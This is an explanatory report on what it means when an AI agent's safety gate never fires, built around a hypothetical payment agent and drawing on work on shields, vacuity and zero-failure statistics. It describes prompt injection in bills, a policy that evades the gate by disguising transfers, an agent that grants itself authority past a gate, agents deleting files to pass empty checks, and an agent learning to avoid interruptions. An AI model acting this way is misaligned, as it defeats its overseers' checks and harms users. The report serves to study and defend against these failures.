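# Learned avoidance or structural exclusion: what it shows when an AI system never triggers its safety gate

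## What a safety gate is, and what its activation rate counts

A safety gate is a component that checks each action an AI system proposes and lets it through, blocks it or replaces it with a safer one. Engineers put gates on robots and other automatically controlled machines, and on software agents that use a language model to operate tools such as payment services or booking systems. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, call a safety gate a shield. Control engineers call it a safety filter, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines as an automatic mechanism that continuously monitors a system's state and modifies the intended action when it detects a risk. Developers of language-model agents mostly call it a guardrail, verifier or gate.

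A safety gate usually keeps a log, which may show that it has never blocked anything. The system may have learned not to propose unsafe actions, or its design may leave it no way to propose them. The gate may also be broken, or the system may never have met a situation that called for an unsafe action. The number of blocked actions is zero in every case, so an operator can't tell from the count which explanation applies, and the difference matters for decisions such as replacing the model or retiring the gate.

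### A payment agent and its gate

Suppose an agent built on a language model reads a user's messages and bills, and makes payments from the user's account. Its gate's only rule is that the agent may not transfer money to a recipient the user has not named.

The policy is the learned part of this system, the model. (Papers on agents also use "policy" for an operator's written rules, but here it always means the model.) When the user types "pay Anna Berg 40 euros", the policy proposes a transfer with a recipient and an amount. No money moves until the gate has checked this proposal. The gate finds Anna Berg in the user's messages and lets the transfer through. Now suppose a bill contains a planted sentence telling the agent to send 500 euros to someone else, an attack called prompt injection. If the policy complies, it proposes a transfer to someone the user never mentioned, and the gate blocks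 it, which counts as an activation.

Real systems come close to this. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) includes a nearly identical example rule for a banking assistant. The gate built in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) differs in a small but important way, because it also admits recipients from the account's transaction history.

An activation does not always prevent the action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates the command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces an unsafe one. A monitor alone can raise an alarm but cannot stop the command. Some interventions are also designed so that the agent can override them. At one severity level in *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' tool calls, the gate withholds the call and returns a warning. If the agent's very next call is identical, the gate treats it as a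 deliberate override and lets it run.

### Activations, attempts and effects

The gate-activation rate is the share of proposals in which the gate blocks or changes something. The attempt rate is the share of proposals that are forbidden, whether or not the gate catches them. The effect rate is the share that are forbidden and that the system carries out. The last two names come from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), which measured attempts in a simulated bank that blocked forbidden transfers, and effects in a second version that let them go through. In this report, both rates describe the same system in the same run.

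The invented numbers below show how much the rates can differ. Each system makes 1,000 proposals. A gate is sound if it never lets a forbidden action through.

| System | Attempts | Activations | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless policy, sound gate | 40 (4%) | 50 (5%) | 0 |
| Careless policy, gate that misses one tool | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
| Careless policy, gate that reads the wrong field | 40 (4%) | 0 | 40 (4%) |
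| Trained policy, sound gate | 0 | 10 (1%) | 0 |

In the top row, the gate blocks all 40 forbidden transfers. It also blocks 10 legitimate ones, because the user wrote "my landlord" and the proposal gave the landlord's surname. In the next row, the agent can also schedule payments through a tool that the gate does not cover, and 30 of the 40 forbidden transfers go that way. The gate that reads the wrong field blocks no transfers. In the bottom row, training has removed the forbidden proposals, but the 10 false alarms remain. The only system with an activation rate of zero therefore carries out every forbidden transfer. If the trained policy also copied each name exactly as the user typed it, its row would hold three zeros, and its activation rate would be the same as in the row above.

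*VIGIL* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for agents, notes that a runtime monitor can fail by missing a real violation or by blocking a harmless run. An activation count includes both correct blocks and false alarms but omits misses. The count also depends as much on the policy as on the gate. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), one gate had something to catch in 3% of episodes with one model and in 24% with two others.

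An activation rate also needs a stated unit, because a blocked agent may try again within the same episode, which is one whole task from start to finish. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a gate denied 11 requests from coding agents. Those requests came from only 5 of 90 steps, and 7 came from a single step.

### Safety as a property of runs

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished a program's safety properties, which are claims that something will not happen, from its liveness properties, which are claims that something must happen. He wanted proofs because he was studying programs whose parts run side by side, where events can occur in too many different orders to test them all.

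*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines safety properties formally. An execution σ is an infinite sequence of states, and a property P is a set of executions. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ, consisting of its first i states, such that σᵢ followed by any continuation is still outside P. Every violation therefore happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls σᵢ a bad prefix.

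For the payment agent, the safety property is that no transfer ever reaches a recipient the user has not named. An agent that never pays anybody satisfies this property. If a transfer does reach an unnamed recipient, the record of the run up to and including the first such transfer is a bad prefix. A later refund does not change this, because the transfer still happened. "Every payment the user requests eventually goes out" is a liveness property, because a payment that has not gone out may still go out later, however long it has waited.

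A gate also works with bad prefixes, since at any moment it has access only to the run so far. It can block the step that would complete one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterised the rules that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring execution. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* summarise Schneider's theorem as stating that such monitors enforce only safety properties. According to the slides, a monitor needs control at every relevant event, the power to block, and protection against tampering. The gate that missed the scheduling tool did not meet the first requirement.

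### Excluding the proposal and excluding the effect

The "something" that must not happen can be either carrying out a forbidden transfer or proposing one. A sound gate guarantees that the system never carries one out, but the system may still propose one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two arrangements. A shield can be placed before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it overwrites unsafe choices. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the first arrangement action masking and divides the second into replacement, which substitutes some safe action, and projection, which substitutes the nearest safe one. In the payment agent, masking would mean that the policy could only pick a recipient from a list of people the user has named. A gate placed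 after that list would never fire, however badly the policy had learned. If the policy filled in a free text field instead, it could propose any recipient, and the gate would have to catch the forbidden ones.

A zero activation rate therefore gives information about what the agent proposes. It adds nothing to the case that a sound gate prevents forbidden transfers, because the gate would prevent them just as well while firing a thousand times a day. Dhuri distinguishes the two, describing the rate of forbidden requests getting past the gate as zero by construction and judging the agents by the requests that the gate denied. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a gate that repairs faulty stop controls in agent software, where the gate suppresses the effect but the underlying fault continues behind it.

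### Learned avoidance and structural exclusion

Learned avoidance means that training has made forbidden proposals rare or absent on the inputs seen, though the system could still produce them. Structural exclusion means that the system's design makes it impossible to produce or carry out the forbidden action, whatever the policy has learned. Neither term is standard, but researchers make much the same distinction under other names, such as internalised safety versus shielding, attempted versus executed violations, or suppression versus removal.

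Learned avoidance and structural exclusion differ in what happens when conditions change. Learned avoidance may fail if the agent receives bills with injected instructions of a kind absent from its training. It may gradually weaken if the agent is trained further with a reward for every invoice settled. It may also disappear at once if someone replaces the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Yu and colleagues note in the NOMOS paper that some models resist injection on their own, but nothing guarantees this restraint will survive a change of model. The menu of named recipients still works after all three changes, and fails only if somebody alters it or adds another way to pay.

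Learned avoidance can persist after the gate is switched off, at least on familiar inputs, and the menu of available actions can stay the same. But if the gate was the only structure that excluded the forbidden transfer, switching it off removes the exclusion. Alshiekh and colleagues use a shield that overwrites actions, and they keep it running after training because unsafe actions may remain in the final policy.

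### Six explanations of a zero

Suppose the payment agent has run for a month with no activations. At least six explanations fit.

1. The policy avoids the harm. This is learned avoidance. It has learned to ignore recipients that come from bills and not from the user.

2. The policy avoids only detection. Say the gate compares names, and training penalised every block. The policy may have come to write "Anna Berg" in the name field with an attacker's account number beside it. This is detector avoidance: training has removed what the gate detects while the harm continues.

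3. The design rules the proposal out, as the menu does.

4. The policy is incapable. An agent that cannot fill in a transfer correctly will not send money to a stranger, or to anyone. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a case with robots that lost points for bringing objects near a stove or candle. On one task a pilot method lowered the hazard score, but successful completions fell from 48% to 8%, and the paper attributes the improvement to that failure.

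5. No occasion arose. If no bill contained a planted instruction, the gate had nothing to catch. A check that succeeds for this reason is a vacuous pass. Yu and colleagues treated one NOMOS rule correctly in this respect: the replayed runs contained no relevant calls to the tool it guarded, and they reported the rule as unobserved rather than passed. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which surrounds a chatbot with several gates, found that removing one of them left attack success on the standard test sets unchanged. On probes that exercised that gate directly, the block rate fell from 75% to zero.

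6. The gate is broken or blind. A broken gate does not run its check properly; a blind gate runs a check that does not cover the harmful action. In one version of NOMOS, rules looked for a field called "recipient" in tools that had no such field. They refused nothing in any run, and all 15 successful attacks in a simulated workplace chat passed through such a rule. A blind gate can also have excellent figures. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) gives its gate an interception rate of 100%, and warns that the gate's own criterion supplied the definition of "unsafe". Proposals that were dangerous only as a sequence lay outside it.

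An obvious next step is a gate-off test, running the policy in simulation or a sandbox with the gate disabled. If the gate changed nothing during the month, an exact repeat of the month without it would come out the same under all six explanations, unless the policy reacts to the gate's presence. Such a reaction is plausible, since an agent in Dhuri's tests listed the running processes and the gate's was among them. Otherwise, the test is informative only if the tester goes beyond the original inputs or measures the harm directly instead of counting what the gate would have flagged.

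| Explanation | Gate off, same inputs | Gate off, conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the harm | No forbidden transfers; ordinary payments work | Some may appear with unfamiliar inputs, new incentives or new weights |
| Avoids only detection | Harmful transfers continue in their disguised form | They may drop the disguise if training continues without the gate |
| Design rules it out | None | None until the design changes |
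| Incapable | None; ordinary payments fail too | They may appear with a more capable model |
| No occasion arose | None | They may appear once a bill contains a planted instruction |
| Gate broken or blind | Forbidden transfers continue as before | They continue wherever the policy proposes them |

Detector avoidance and a broken gate look alike here, because money was already leaving the account while the gate was on. Known-positive replay, in which a tester feeds the gate examples it should catch, such as a plain transfer to a stranger, helps tell them apart. A broken gate misses the transfer, while a gate that the policy has learned to get around still catches it. To detect a blind gate, the tester has to take the examples from somewhere other than the gate's own rule, or the gate will pass the test.

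### Whose safety

"The payment agent is safe" can be a claim about the policy, the gate or the whole system, and each claim needs different evidence. The attempt rate is evidence about the policy. Known-positive replay, or a proof of soundness, is evidence about the gate. For the whole system, the evidence is the effect rate across every route by which money can leave the account. The careless policy behind a sound gate makes a system that is safe with respect to this rule, but the same policy would be dangerous without such a gate.

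A correct rule at one checkpoint does not secure the other routes. According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), whether enforcement is complete depends on the tools an agent holds rather than the rules. The agent in that paper had access to the tool that grants authority to release information. It granted itself that authority and then released the information, and the gate allowed the release. A payment agent could bypass its gate in the same way if it could add names to the list of people "the user has named".

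A gate that applies its rule without error may still leave the user exposed, because the rule can permit some harm. In the NOMOS banking tests, the agent tried to pay the attacker or hand over the attacker's chosen password in 122 of 288 attack trials, and the gate stopped it every time. In 8 trials, though, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying somebody already in the account's transaction history. The gate allowed these payments because the rule permits them.

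## What a count of zero proves, in logic and in statistics

A month's log covers a finite number of proposals, while a safety property is a claim about every run the system could ever have. One forbidden transfer in the log refutes the claim "this agent never proposes a forbidden transfer", but a log with none proves the claim only if it contains every possible run. Otherwise, two policies could leave the same log of 10,000 harmless payments even though one never pays a stranger and the other pays one at payment 10,001. Logging every possible run is conceivable for a small controller with a few thousand possible inputs, no memory and no randomness, but infeasible for an agent that reads free text.

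### What follows if the gate is sound

A sound gate blocks every forbidden proposal. If its log records no activations over n proposals, then none of those proposals was forbidden. The attempt rate for those n proposals is therefore exactly zero, which follows from logic without any statistics.

The argument rests on two premises, that the gate is sound and that it examined every proposal. The log cannot establish either, because the count would also be zero if the gate had never run. The conclusion also covers only the proposals up to aₙ, which the policy made last month. It leaves open what the policy could propose next month, so it cannot distinguish learned avoidance from structural exclusion.

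### A guarantee from the first step

Some gates for robots and vehicles allow an action only after finding a way to stay safe afterwards, which makes the absence of an intervention more informative. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) built such a gate in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*. At each timestep, it computes the state that the policy's proposed input would lead to. It then samples many plans from that state, each a fixed number of future inputs long, and simulates them. If at least one plan avoids every failure state, such as a collision, the gate allows the proposed input and stores the best plan. If every plan fails, the gate instead carries out the next input of the plan it stored earlier.

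Park and colleagues proved that if this gate does not intervene at step 0, the system stays safe at every later step. The proof assumes that a known rule with no randomness determines the next state from the current state and the input. It also assumes that every sampled plan ends in a set of safe states where the system can remain indefinitely, and that the gate has a control law that keeps it there. For a robot, standing still can serve as that set, but the plans must then be longer than the time the robot needs to stop under maximum braking.

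The proof is by induction. If the gate does not intervene at step 0, it has stored a safe plan that ends at a standstill. At each later step, it either accepts the new proposal and stores a new plan of the same kind, or applies the first input of the stored plan and adds a "stay stopped" input to the end. Either way, a safe plan is ready for the next step.

The first step, where the gate does not intervene, only starts the induction. The guarantee covers the policy and the gate together, so it still holds if the gate intervenes at every later step. In simulated tests at a road intersection with three, four and five vehicles, the policy alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases, respectively. With the gate there were no collisions, and the gate intervened in 8%, 21% and 38% of cases.

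The payment agent's gate does not need the first step to pass without triggering it, because refusing a transfer is always possible and never breaks the rule. A car at speed, by contrast, cannot become safe by doing nothing.

### The same policy under different gates

The intersection figures also show the gate intervening in more cases than would have ended in a collision. How often this happens depends on the gate's design. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare gates by their filter-inactive sets. A gate's filter-inactive set is the set of safe states in which it leaves the policy's input unchanged:

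I = {x in C : π_sf(x) = π_nom(x)}

Here C is the set of safe states, π_nom(x) is the policy's input in state x, and π_sf(x) is the input the gate outputs. The per-state activation rate is the share of visited states outside I.

The comparison covers three gates that all rely on a backup policy, a known manoeuvre that brings the system to a safe place. Model Predictive Shielding accepts the main policy's input if the system could follow that policy for one update interval and then switch safely to the backup. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the input if any works. Backup CBF (control barrier function) computes the input closest to the main policy's that keeps the system where the backup can still bring it to safety.

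Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper accepts the policy's input in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does. This holds because gatekeeper tries the one switching time that Model Predictive Shielding tests, along with others. Gatekeeper also accepts the input wherever Backup CBF does within the region from which the backup works, except at states on the boundary of Backup CBF's inactive set. The differences were large in simulation. The table gives the share of time each gate left the same policy's input unchanged, averaged over five trials.

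| Gate | Hallway with a moving obstacle | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% |

On the highway, the policy's own lane was clear, but two of the gates commanded a lane change anyway. An engineer could therefore have cut the intervention rate from 39% to zero by replacing Backup CBF with gatekeeper, without retraining the policy. The percentages do not depend only on the inactive sets, since each gate also steers the vehicle into different states.

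A gate's settings also affect how often it activates. Park and colleagues tested their gate on a fixed grid of robot positions. It intervened at 4,717 positions when it sampled 379 plans and at 4,549 when it sampled 7,569, because a wider search finds a safe plan more often. A fall in the activation rate is evidence of a change in the policy only if the gate and its settings stayed the same.

### Vacuous passes

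A check can also succeed because it had nothing to examine. This problem is well known in model checking, where a program explores every reachable state of a system's model to decide whether a formula holds. The formula "every request eventually receives an answer" holds in a system where no request ever occurs. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer et al., 2001) gives a test for such cases. A formula passes vacuously in one of its parts if replacing that part with anything else leaves the result unchanged. In the example, "receives an answer" could become "receives no answer" and the formula would still hold. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) extends the test to a richer class of formulas. It also covers the search for an "interesting witness", a run that satisfies the formula non-vacuously.

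The same replacement works on a gate's log. If a month contained no forbidden proposals, then "the gate blocked every forbidden proposal" and "the gate let every forbidden proposal through" are both true of that month.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Its gates decide whether an agent has finished a task by checking the files the agent was supposed to produce or repair. Let P be the condition that the gate checks. The gate is vacuous if P(∅) holds, where ∅ means that those files are absent or empty. The paper proves that for any vacuous gate, there is an agent that passes in one attempt while achieving none of the task's purpose. The agent deletes the files, which it is allowed to edit, so no tamper protection triggers. Since P(∅) holds, the gate passes.

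They had shipped such a gate themselves. In one task, the agent had to repair a set of bookkeeping transactions that did not reconcile. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks, since its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize. The easiest way to pass the gate was therefore to delete every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate did not check for deletions.

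A gate's own search can also leave it with nothing to check. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a reference list of law reports and verified each match against the same list. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave it a made-up case from a series missing from the list, the search found no citations. The gate therefore counted no invalid ones and passed the document. An invented citation is more likely than a real one to name an unlisted series, so the gate was more likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch.

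The catalogue contains 47 vacuous gates, found in code that had passed review. Reviewers missed them because each line was correct by itself. The fault lay in applying "every" to a collection that could be empty. A release gate that passes a build after running no checks has the same fault, as does a claim that an agent committed zero violations when it made zero writes.

The remedy is to require that what the gate checks exists, and where possible that there is enough of it. The repaired bookkeeping gate keeps a list of the original transactions and confirms that none has disappeared, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them. Somebody has to choose the minimum amount, and setting it too high makes the gate reject legitimate work.

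For the payment agent, the equivalent is to publish, beside how often the gate activated, how many transfers the agent proposed, how many bills it read, and how many of those bills contained a planted instruction. These counts also need checking. In one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' tasks, the log showed an agent using up all its attempts and failing, but the agent's program had exited each time without doing anything because it lacked a setting it needed to load its configuration.

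Requiring that something exist does not help when the party being checked supplies the value that the gate reads. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation. One of their rules required every passing verdict to come with a non-empty explanation, but the code relied on the explanation object to report whether it was empty. An object written to report that it was not empty satisfied the rule without containing an explanation. The payment gate that compares only names has the same weakness. To fix this, the gate has to look up the account's owner in a source that the policy cannot edit.

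### An upper bound from zero activations

Suppose now that the occasions were real, the gate is sound, and the operator wants to know how often the policy might make a forbidden proposal in future. Assume that the n proposals in the log are independent and that each was forbidden with the same probability p. The probability of seeing no activation is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this equals 5%:

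(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 proposals, the bound is 0.03%.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain what such a figure means in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. If the true rate were worse than the bound, the system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. That is different from a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound, which would also depend on the assessor's prior beliefs. Even a low bound can allow many forbidden proposals. At a bank whose agent makes a million payments a month, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 of them every month.

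If the gate misses some forbidden proposals, the bound on p is weaker. A gate that catches a share s of them activates with probability sp, so the bound becomes roughly 3/(sn). Catching only half of them doubles the bound to 0.06%. If the gate catches none, s = 0 and its log gives no bound.

### The evidence for exclusion over avoidance

The usual way to compare two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the record is under one than under the other. Here the hypotheses are that the design excludes forbidden transfers and that the policy has learned to avoid them. If the design excludes them, zero activations are certain. If the policy has learned to avoid them but still makes 1 forbidden proposal in 100,000, the probability of zero activations in 10,000 proposals is 0.99999^10,000, or 0.905. The ratio is 1/0.905, or about 1.1 to 1 in favor of exclusion. An operator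 who began with even odds should now assign exclusion a probability of 52.5%.

| Proposals with no activation | 95% upper bound on the rate | Probability of zero if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Likelihood ratio for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.990 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.905 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.368 | 2.7 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.050 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

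A long record of zero activations can therefore be strong evidence against one particular rate of failure, but not against learned avoidance in general, because the system may fail less often than the table assumes. If its true rate is 1 in 10 million, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 30 million proposals with no activations.

A longer record of zero activations makes ordinary avoidance less probable, but it does not help distinguish structural exclusion from a gate that never runs its check. Both make zero activations certain, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, whether the record covers ten proposals or ten million. The same is true if no occasion for a forbidden proposal could arise. Known-positive replay can separate these explanations in an afternoon.

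### Clustering, changing inputs and selection

The 3/n bound assumes that proposals are independent, that conditions stay constant, and that nobody selected the policy because it had never triggered the gate. Operating records tend to violate all three assumptions.

Forbidden proposals often come in clusters, as the denied requests did in Dhuri's tests of coding agents. A bill with a planted instruction may stay in the agent's working context and influence every payment until the task ends. Salako and Zhao describe clustering with a model by Klotz that has two parameters. The overall probability of failure is x, and the probability that one failure is followed by another is λ. The probability of n successes in a row is then

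(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs averaging ten, and for small x the bound grows from about 3/n to about 3/(0.1n). The 10,000 payments then provide as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If λ is 1, the expression becomes 1 − x for every n. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands could then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999, and further testing would provide no more evidence.

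The bound can fail when the inputs change, even if the tests are independent. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 payments involved a bill with a planted instruction, and the agent resisted all 10. For such bills, n is 10 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. If attackers later plant instructions in one bill out of twenty, the overall rate of forbidden proposals could reach 26% of 5%, or about 1.3%, with no change in the agent's policy. That is more than forty times the 0.03% bound the operator calculated from the full log.

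Selection is harder to notice. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate policies on 10,000 proposals each, and every candidate has a true activation rate of 0.03%. Each has a 5% chance of producing no activations, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team ships a policy that produced none and quotes the usual bound, it is relying on a test that at least one candidate had a 64% chance of passing, not the 5% that the bound assumes. Training that penalises every block also selects for zero activations, from a far larger number of candidates. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) allows for the possibility that developers have already tuned a system to pass the test meant to certify it.

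*Bounded Loops* gives a measured example, although the developers had adjusted the gates rather than the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates on deliberately damaged files, repaired the gates that let damage through, and tested again. The repaired gates accepted none of 209 damaged files, which gave an upper bound of 1.8% on the acceptance rate. They then froze the gates and damaged the files in new ways, and the gates accepted 23.3% of them. This last test was informative because nobody had used it to improve the gates. An operator can test a policy the same way by freezing it and collecting a new record on inputs that were not used in training or selection.

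### Very high reliability

Even with independent tests and no selection, the rule of three requires a very long record to show that failures are very rare. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about safety-critical software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a 95% bound at that rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. Redundancy does not avoid the problem. An engineer could multiply the failure probabilities of several separately written programs if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish independence at such low rates either.

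Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it roughly an even chance of running as long again without failing. If every probability of success per trial from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the probability of n more successes after n successes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half for any large n. With only the log as evidence, a month of 10,000 payments that never triggered the gate therefore supports only about even odds that the next 10,000 won't trigger it either.

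The difficulty is the number of tests required, and for some strict targets that number is feasible. Salako and Zhao cite the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where the target for one subsystem was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests.

However, assessors usually know more about a system than its log records, and conservative Bayesian inference uses that knowledge. Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the tests. Few assessors could justify a complete distribution, so the conservative method requires only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

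A simple case shows how much this can change. Suppose that study of the design makes an assessor 90% confident that forbidden proposals are impossible, so that p is exactly zero. The assessor has no view about p in the remaining 10%. After n quiet proposals, the probability that the next n are also quiet is

(0.9 + 0.1y²)/(0.9 + 0.1y), where y = (1 − p)ⁿ

The least favourable p makes y about 0.49 and the result 97.4%. The assessor can therefore claim at least 97.4%, where Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed observer could claim only 50%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 90%, which the assessor obtained by examining the design and could not have obtained from the log.

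This calculation again assumes independent tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao studied assessors who allow a 5% chance that successes cluster and a 5% chance that they alternate with failures. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessors' conservative confidence that the system meets a target of one failure in 10,000 rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this eventually happens whenever a continuous prior allows any chance of clustering. A very long run of successes is so improbable for a system with independent failures that a less favourable explanation becomes more likely. Their examples are tests that were too easy and a faulty checker that missed the failures. For the payment agent, these would mean that there were no planted instructions or that the gate was broken. They found that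 such beliefs can make testing futile when the prior evidence is weak.

Losing confidence because nothing went wrong may seem perverse. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers a related complaint, that the method sometimes returns a confidence of zero. The method can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow, so a zero shows that the evidence does not yet rule out the unfavourable case. Salako and Zhao recommend investigating that case directly. Their preliminary results suggest that the problem shrinks considerably if the assessor has some justified confidence that the software has no faults.

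If developers correct the policy after a gate has fired once, restarting the count at zero assumes that the correction worked. The 2025 paper also cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that the conservative course is to keep the old failure in the record and assume the correction made no difference.

### Estimating rare failures in language models

Researchers on language models face the same shortage of data. A test set may contain a thousand prompts, while a deployed model answers billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent in use. Much of the newest work tries to learn more from each test than that nothing happened.

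Running the same prompt repeatedly can reveal risks that a single run misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of runs that produce the unwanted behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts may both produce a harmless answer on the first try, even if one fails once in 100 runs and the other once in a million. Most of the risk in deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the paper's method forecasts how high these will go as the number of prompts grows.

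The forecast first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

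The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source, so it does not account for new kinds of attack. It is also sensitive to which prompts are in the test set because it relies on ten data points. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies across a set of prompts more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation.

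Pernice and Aranguri studied individual prompts. They took harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused in all of 100 runs and checked whether it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. It did for some requests and not for others, so a count of zero in 100 runs had not distinguished the two groups. They could tell the groups apart as well as plain repetition does, with up to 30 times fewer runs, by using a version of the model with its refusals removed.

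Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also use unsafe versions of a model. They sample from one that often produces harmful outputs, then weight each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Zero failures in 500 ordinary samples would only have shown that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

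Another approach breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to study very long and very repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method finds the prompts that lead to the longest answers, generates similar prompts, keeps those that lead to even longer answers, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes each of four rounds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the model used to generate the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates to expect in deployment.

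*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses training to make forecasts easier. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part and a large part that stands in for deployment, then trains the agent so that its results on the small part predict the worst case in the large one. An agent trained not to trigger its gate provides no such basis for prediction.

These methods need more detail than whether the gate triggered. Eshra and colleagues' method needs a severity that can rise by degrees, and Jones and colleagues' score is undefined for a prompt whose elicitation probability is exactly zero. For the payment agent, a tester could record the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's account number each time it fills in a recipient. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues similarly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a revealing keyword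 within it. With such measurements, a tester might find that two agents with no blocked transfers differ a thousandfold in how close they came to attempting one.

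## What different learning algorithms do when a gate overrides them

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed policy, but many policies learn with a gate already in place, so every override feeds back into training. Some learning algorithms learn to avoid triggering the gate, while others learn as if it did not exist. To interpret an activation rate that falls or stays high, an operator therefore needs to know which kind of algorithm produced the policy.

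### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the theory with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns a larger reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, which earns it nothing. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors permanently. This ends the interruptions, but the designers wanted the boxes fetched and did not intend the shutdowns as a punishment.

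Another example in the paper has only two states. In the first, action b pays 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a pays 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, a pays 1 and leads back to the first, but an operator sometimes forces the agent to take b, which pays nothing there. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, and always choosing b in the first state is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, always choosing a is worth less than 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore settles on b in the first state, and the interruptions stop because it never enters the second state again.

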